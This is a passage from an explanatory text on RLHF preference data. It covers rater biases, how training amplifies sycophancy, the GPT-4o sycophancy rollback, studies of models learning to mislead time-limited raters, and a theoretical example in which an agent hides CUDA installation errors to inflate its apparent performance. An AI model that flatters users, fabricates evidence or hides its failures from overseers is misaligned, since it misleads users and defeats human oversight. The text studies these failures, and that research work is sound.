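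In a study by Jain and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy seems to have fixed some of the raters' errors but left most of them in place, which suggests that carelessness was not the main problem. Raters were paid by the hour, and some were offered double pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the 280 sentences the AI fact-checker had been unsure about, raters working without assistance were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% accurate without it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the subset the AI had judged wrongly, they were 67.1% accurate with the bonus and 61.4% accurate without it, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

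Flawed instructions are another source of error, and they affect every rater who follows them. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, describes a contract of about $500,000 under which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. Developers expect to throw away more of the early batches because they and the vendor are still working out what the raters should do.

Even attentive raters with clear instructions may not judge what they have been asked to judge. Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors in the mismatched responses, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the more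 specific judgements. Particular errors were also more closely related to the overall score when raters checked for them before giving it, so a developer's checklist can change what raters reward.

Some raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. Casper and colleagues describe this as increasingly common among knowledge workers and point out that it defeats the purpose of human oversight, but they give no figure for raters. If several raters consult the same chatbot, their labels look independent but come from one source, so majority voting preserves the chatbot's biases.

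### Agreement among experts

Hiring specialists addresses a lack of knowledge, but specialists do not necessarily agree. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses to invented messages about mental health. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each one. After discussing the scales and practising together for 90 minutes, they separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the likelihood of harm.

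Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses rather than disagreement and error. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.223 and 0.556.

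The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 and said in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The two psychiatrists' scores for this factor differed by an average of 1.69 points.

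The psychiatrists also tended to disagree more where a bad response could be most dangerous. Their scores differed from the three-person average by about 0.60 points for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies, which neither averaging nor further training would reconcile. The interviews support this, but the dispute over the limits of AI also seems to reflect a gap in the instructions. Specifying whether a response needed an explicit reminder of those limits would probably have brought the scores closer together, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about whether to require one. The study had only three psychiatrists, and because each rated every response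 once, it cannot show how consistent each psychiatrist was.

The figures may also overstate the problem for RLHF. Both measures count a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, but a strict rater and a lenient one can still choose the same response from a pair. The results are more worrying for safety tests that use absolute scores.

### Changes in a rater's state

The same person may also judge differently from one week to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use "rater state" to mean a person's emotions, attention and self-regulation while rating. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain start to prefer responses that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. If many raters work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material, their preferences could shift together.

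Raters may come to prefer validating responses as they see more distressing material, but there is no direct evidence for this hypothesis. Reports of violent material, heavy workloads, insecure contracts and little psychological support come mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that such conditions change preference labels. The most direct test would track individual raters' preferences as their exposure to distressing material increases, but companies do not publish the records this requires. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

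Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit that outsiders could carry out. It uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions, and collects at least five responses to each prompt from every model. Auditors would measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and its ratio of validation to practical suggestions. If the hypothesis is right, these features should be strongest on distressing prompts and near normal on neutral ones, whereas a general preference for warmth would raise them on all four types of prompt.

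Such a pattern would not identify the cause, since a company might deliberately train its model to respond this way. The planned pilot, which would compare three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, cannot identify the cause either, because GPT-4o rather than people judged the newly generated preference pairs for that model. The pilot can only test whether the measurements are reliable and whether they detect differences between versions.

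### Length

Raters also reward features that are visible at a glance, such as length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked how often a rule of always picking the longer response would match existing preference labels. It matched 55.7% of the human labels in WebGPT, a dataset of answers to general questions. It matched 59.6% of the labels for technical questions, where website users' votes determined the better answer, and 63.1% in a dataset of conversations generated by a language model.

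A longer answer may contain more useful information, so not all of the preference for length is error. But the reward models exaggerated this fairly mild preference. On WebGPT, the correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.72, and RLHF raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on the generated conversations and 53% on the technical questions.

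This seems to happen because length is easy to learn. The reward models' predictions remained uncertain for most training pairs. In most of the pairs they predicted confidently, the longer response had won, and when a confident prediction was wrong, the model had usually scored the longer response higher.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. This result can't be fully explained by a preference for length that the judges may have, because when the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the original model, the answers were even longer but the judges preferred them only 48% of the time.

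Attempts to correct the bias toward longer answers had mixed results. One method discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. For technical questions, this cut the average answer from 257 to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model then identified the preferred answer in only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than guessing.

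These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, but the preference for length also appears elsewhere. Hosking and colleagues found that their raters preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem, and Stiennon and colleagues' summaries succeeded partly because of their length. Lambert still lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data, along with formatting, the opening words of a response and agreement with the user (covered in the next section). Lambert considers verbosity and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than many of the other biases.

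### Assertiveness

Detecting a confident falsehood is harder than counting words because it requires knowing the facts. Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many factual errors raters notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowd workers to mark errors in the responses. The researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves.

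| Hidden instruction | Factual error rate according to raters | Factual error rate according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the raters found the fewest there. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven errors in the assertive responses, compared with more than half in the cautious ones. Majority voting would not correct this, because the assertive tone misled the raters in the same direction.

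The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Their length may explain why they had fewer errors, but not why raters noticed a larger share of those errors.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), though better answers may simply have seemed more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive.

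## Why models learn to agree with the user

Raters may also reward agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. A model trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, meaning it endorses what the user believes or wants to hear even when that is inaccurate or unwise.

### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds a guess that it does. A model that answers yes may be sycophantic, or it may lack the right answer. Researchers check by asking the same question without the guess. If the model now answers no, it could have answered correctly the first time but matched the user's guess instead. If it answers yes again, it lacks the right answer, and training it to resist users' guesses wouldn't help.

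*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. This definition excludes legitimate adaptation, such as agreeing with a user who is right or giving a vegetarian recipe to someone who wants one. Sycophancy also differs from politeness, since a model can correct a user kindly, and even a curt "yes" can be sycophantic.

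A model can also flatter users while contradicting them, for example by telling a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they did what was right for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes two benchmarks that measure different forms of sycophancy and ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures explicit agreement with factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which includes personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault.

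### Do raters prefer agreement?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the evidence of sycophancy back to a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. That study and later ones found that sycophancy often increased with model size and after preference training. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held constant. These results suggested a simple explanation: people like agreement, so RLHF teaches models to agree.

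Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this explanation against three public datasets of human preferences, using an AI grader to score how agreeable each response was. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests themselves. They preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries.

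Much of this preference is appropriate. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the datasets diverged:

| Dataset | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | −2.3 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation. But the Chatbot Arena figure is a serious exception, since those voters favoured agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Even if raters prefer agreement only when the user is right, a reward model trained mostly on such cases may learn to reward agreement in general.

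### What users like, and what flattery does to them

Developers also train on feedback from users, who have more at stake than hired raters. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to endorse their actions or to disapprove of them. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's responses about 9% higher in quality and said they were more likely to use it again. In related experiments,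 participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. After a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like did not significantly change its effect on people's judgement, so the harm came from the endorsement, not the friendly tone.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they show only that people prefer approval to condemnation, not that they prefer flattery to balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues say a neutral condition would have been hard to build because people often took neutral replies as approval.

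In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 participants each complete ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot.

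The ordinary chatbot nevertheless brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they were without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected sycophantic advice to drive people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn from the information in the advice and discount the flattery they expect. Their tasks had little to do with users' self-image, which may be why the results are so much better than those for personal conflicts.

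Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a compatible result. Users gave an assistant designed to put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic version 4.47, but the default assistant did not differ significantly from the sycophantic versions. People seem to penalise disagreement more than they reward flattery beyond what they are used to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), however, most people who were given a choice picked a sycophantic assistant over more balanced ones, because the conversation was easy and they felt understood rather than because of the quality of its advice.

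For training, it makes no difference whether raters love flattery or merely dislike correction, because either attitude produces the same reward gap.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues prove exactly when such a gap makes a model more sycophantic. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The optimal policy derived earlier multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by Z, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. With E standing for an average over those same responses, the trained policy agrees at a rate of E[A · exp(r/β)] / Z. Subtracting the original rate, E[A], gives

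change in agreement = (E[A · exp(r/β)] − E[A] · Z) / Z = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive if exp(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. Z is always positive. Training therefore raises agreement with a false belief exactly when agreement covaries positively, under the reference model, with the exponentiated reward. (This is one of the papers that use β for the reciprocal.)

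Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time and corrects it the other 60%, and the reward is 1.0 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for agreeing and 2.72 for correcting, so Z = 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 × 2.72 = 4.59. The trained policy then agrees 0.4 × 7.39 / 4.59 = 64% of the time.

The KL penalty does little to stop a model from learning to agree with the user more often, because the reference model already agrees often. Raising the rate of agreement from 40% to 64% takes only 0.12 nats of divergence, whereas raising it from 1% to 64% would take 2.3 nats. Shapira and colleagues note that if the reference model sticks to its answer whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify. Strong optimisation can still make agreement common, as it can with any rare answer that has a higher reward. At β = 0.1, a starting rate of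 1% becomes 60%.

When optimisation is weak, the average rewards for agreeing and correcting are enough to predict whether training will increase agreement. When it is strong, a few very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose that agreeing always earns 1, while correcting earns 0 nine times in ten and 3 one time in ten, when the correction is excellent. Agreement has the higher average reward, and weak optimisation (β = 2) raises it from 40% to 45% of responses. Under stronger optimisation (β = 0.5), the high reward for excellent corrections outweighs this advantage, and agreement falls to 11%. Rare but very appealing flattery would instead push agreement up, so a developer who checks only average rewards could wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

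Best-of-N selection works similarly, but it weights each response by a power of its reward percentile instead of by exp(r/β). If 40% of responses agree with the user and all of them score higher than every correction, the best of two responses agrees 64% of the time and the best of ten agrees over 99% of the time.

### How raters create the gap

Shapira and colleagues prove that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters choose agreement over correction. Under this model, a gap of 0.5 in favor of the agreeing response means that raters choose it over the correcting one 62% of the time.

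Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward than correction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of beating a correction, while the tenth is so absurd that it has a 1% chance. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so the average reward favours correction. Raters who almost unanimously reject the worst flattery can therefore offset their mild preference for the rest.

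This bias favours whichever side the user is on. The same raters could prefer a sceptical answer when a climate sceptic asks and an activist answer when an activist asks. Developers therefore cannot remove the bias by collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it and so think a correction is wrong. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts should give labels more biased towards agreement than independent raters would, because they bring the same misconceptions to the prompt and the rating. Those labels should in turn produce more sycophantic models.

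The preference data only partly fit this conjecture. Chatbot Arena voters, who are real users, showed by far the largest gap for invalid moral claims, but the overall gap was larger among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of raters having written the prompts themselves. A proper test would randomly assign the same prompts and responses either to the people who wrote the prompts or to other raters.

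### Does preference training have to produce sycophancy?

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that comparing responses teaches models to agree with users. When raters choose the better of two responses, they reduce many interdependent considerations to a single choice. Quan Cheng argues that this choice preserves the link between agreement and perceived quality but loses finer distinctions, and writes that "no amount of preference data can eliminate this problem". The paper proposes training models mainly on what people reject, because errors such as false statements are separate and checkable.

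If this were right, rewards learned from human preferences should favour agreement in nearly all cases. Shapira and colleagues measured how often they do, using factual questions where the user either added a mistaken guess or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models trained on human preferences, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

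Each of the three reward models gave agreement a higher average reward than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They favoured correction on most prompts, but the failure rate is still worrying because the questions had known answers.

Shapira and colleagues then used best-of-N selection on responses that a different model had written without special instructions. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher than correction, and fell on prompts where it scored correction higher. Some match was likely because the same reward model had sorted the prompts and selected the responses, but the result shows that a gap measured on staged responses carries over to ordinary ones.

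A model told to support the user may also write in a warmer or more assured style, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or the strength of sentiment. Some of the gap they measured could therefore reflect a preference for style rather than for agreement. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which a user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

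Quan Cheng is right that more labels with the same bias will not help. But whether preference training increases or reduces sycophancy depends on what raters prefer, and it can reduce sycophancy where raters reward correction. That reduction is not guaranteed. The only trained model in the experiment, which was trained with PPO, was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts than the model it started from. Asking raters what is wrong with a response would not solve the problem of shared misconceptions either, since a rater who believes that muscle turns into fat will not mark that claim as an error.

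Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that made an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. They then trained a small Llama model using grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed those values. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised them. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it.

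### A penalty on agreement

If developers cannot remove the bias from the labels, they can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues consider policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference model does, and look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that exactly one such policy exists, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing response to a given prompt.

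The size of λ follows from the condition for amplification. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over its correcting responses. Subtracting λ from the reward multiplies m₁ by exp(−λ/β). Agreement stays at its original rate when the two averages are equal, so

m₁ · exp(−λ/β) = m₀, which gives λ = β · log(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, λ = 0.5 × log(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. This penalty cancels the reward gap, so the trained policy agrees 40% of the time instead of 64%. The penalty does not change the ranking of responses within each group, so training can still favour the clearer of two corrections. The original 40% remains because the penalty is designed only to stop training from making sycophancy worse.

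To apply the penalty, developers need to detect both that the user's belief is false and that the response endorses it. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Recognising false beliefs takes knowledge that the raters may have lacked. Endorsement is also often implicit, as when a model accepts the premise of a question or mentions only the evidence on one side.

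Even a fairly good detector can fail under optimisation. Suppose the detector in the worked example catches 80% of agreeing responses and misses the 20% that agree subtly. With a penalty of 0.5, the trained policy at β = 0.5 agrees 47% of the time, and subtle agreement rises from 8% of all responses to 19%. At β = 0.1, subtle agreement makes up 93% of responses, so the penalty has mostly trained the model to flatter in ways the detector misses.

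Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who estimated agreement from a model's internal activations and subtracted it from the reward, which reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. No one has yet tested whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

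OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users, and also validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

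OpenAI's first, short account of the GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

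A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, and user ratings score agreement 1.0 higher than corrections. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.2. At 60%, it favours agreement by 0.1. If the model agrees 40% of the time before training and β = 0.1, that change raises the trained policy's agreement from 8% to 64%, although neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

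Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release evaluations measured it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

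The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would also win approval in the trial.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, and give users more ways to personalise ChatGPT.

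Personalisation can make models more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged that a model's memory of the user had made sycophancy worse in some cases. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Letting users choose a blunter personality, a different kind of personalisation, might well reduce sycophancy for those who choose it.

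Flattery has persisted. Conlon and Schwardmann gave their decision tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more considerations for the option the user was leaning toward than against it, and the imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024.

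## Answers that raters cannot check

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgments of video clips. The robot learned to hover its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters estimate depth.

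The raters' problem was partial observability, meaning they did not see everything that determined whether the output was good. In other cases, the rater sees everything but can't judge it in the time available, as with a long program that contains a subtle bug. A rater with more time or skill might find the bug, but no amount of studying the robot clip would show whether the hand was touching the object.

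### Too little time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for hurried raters to catch. For reading comprehension, it used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a rater who had the passage got three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, it used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with about 34 tests each. Raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

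The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on QuALITY twice, once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of QuALITY arguments and once with a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward imitated raters in a pilot study, who had typically tried two or three simple tests. It correlated with human ratings almost as well as different raters' ratings correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

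| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The abstract reports that false positives rose by "24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS", which are percentage-point increases. In relative terms, wrong outputs became about 60% more likely to win approval. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely changed, and with the task-specific reward, raters' accuracy fell below chance.

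Raters put at least as much effort into checking the model's answers after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both cases, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Both versions of the model invented evidence when answering reading questions, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which raters noticed, while the trained model usually stayed consistent. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The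 original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

### Why no aim to deceive is needed

Selection alone can produce this pattern. Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time, gives a wrong answer with an obvious flaw 40% of the time, and gives a wrong answer with a hidden flaw 10% of the time. Raters catch the obvious flaws and miss the hidden ones, so the reward is 1 for correct answers, 1 for hidden flaws and 0 for obvious flaws. By the formula for the optimal policy, training at β = 0.5 has this effect:

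| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 76% |
| Wrong, hidden flaw | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong, obvious flaw | 40% | 8% |

Raters approved one in five of the model's wrong answers before training and about two in three afterwards. Training removed the errors that raters could see and left the hidden ones, although no part of the process represents raters' beliefs or is designed to change them.

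In this example the model also became much more accurate, so a rise in false positives doesn't prove that training did harm. Wen and colleagues' result is more worrying because accuracy did not improve. That can happen when a model has no good way to find the right answer but can still make its answers more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. On a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code in response to a trigger, it scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. On the team's own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. This is consistent with the model having no distinct internal state of deceiving anyone, although a detector can fail for many other reasons.

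Rewarding persuasion directly has similar effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for how far they shifted beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest strategies. The models' fabrications came partly from deception and partly from hallucination, meaning falsehoods with no apparent strategy behind them. Conduct and persuasiveness both improved when training combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a better starting model and a reward that also covered the means of persuasion.

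### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on Wen and colleagues' code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the QuALITY experiments, the reward models scored arguments about a story without having access to its text. The model in training was given only a short excerpt from the opening, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

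They then fixed the version that used the general reward model by supplying the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but changing the model or letting it reason must also have mattered. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so the effect on raters in the repaired set-up is unknown. A model that is right 72% of the time could still make errors that are harder to spot, as in the worked example.

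The programming result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but object that the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

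In a reply published with that version, Wen's team say that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. This defence is only partly convincing, because a person with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a suspicious quotation, while a reward model without the passage can't check anything. The QuALITY models therefore trained under conditions closer to the robot hand's than to those of a hurried rater, and APPS is the better evidence about hurried raters.

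### When the rater does not see what matters

An assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of the user's sight, and the user then rates the result. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what RLHF teaches the model in such cases. They assume that the model sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what could have produced the log, estimates the average value of those possibilities, and chooses between logs according to the Bradley-Terry model. Developers have unlimited comparisons but use standard RLHF, which treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. The main theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

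These are generous assumptions about people. The rater wants the right things and weighs the possibilities consistently, and only lacks information. Even so, RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value, which can differ from its true value:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Overestimation is the average amount by which the rater's estimate is too high, with estimates that aren't too high counted as zero. Underestimation is the same average for estimates that are too low. Suppose RLHF selects a policy with a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy. The selected policy's overestimation minus its underestimation must then be larger than the best policy's. So, compared with the best policy, it must have more overestimation, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which they call overjustification,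 or both.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it uses effort that could have gone into the task itself. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only the log. Installing just the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent hides the error message. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time.

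A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after installing the drivers. A rater who finds these two explanations equally likely values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
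| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors even though this rater already suspects concealment half the time. It would teach the agent to log honestly only if the rater suspected concealment more than 5/6 of the time, or about 83%.

But more suspicion can cause overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log means a failure was hidden. Stopping there has an apparent value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying CUDA with honest logging has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so RLHF selects that. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail so that it doesn't appear to have hidden a failure.

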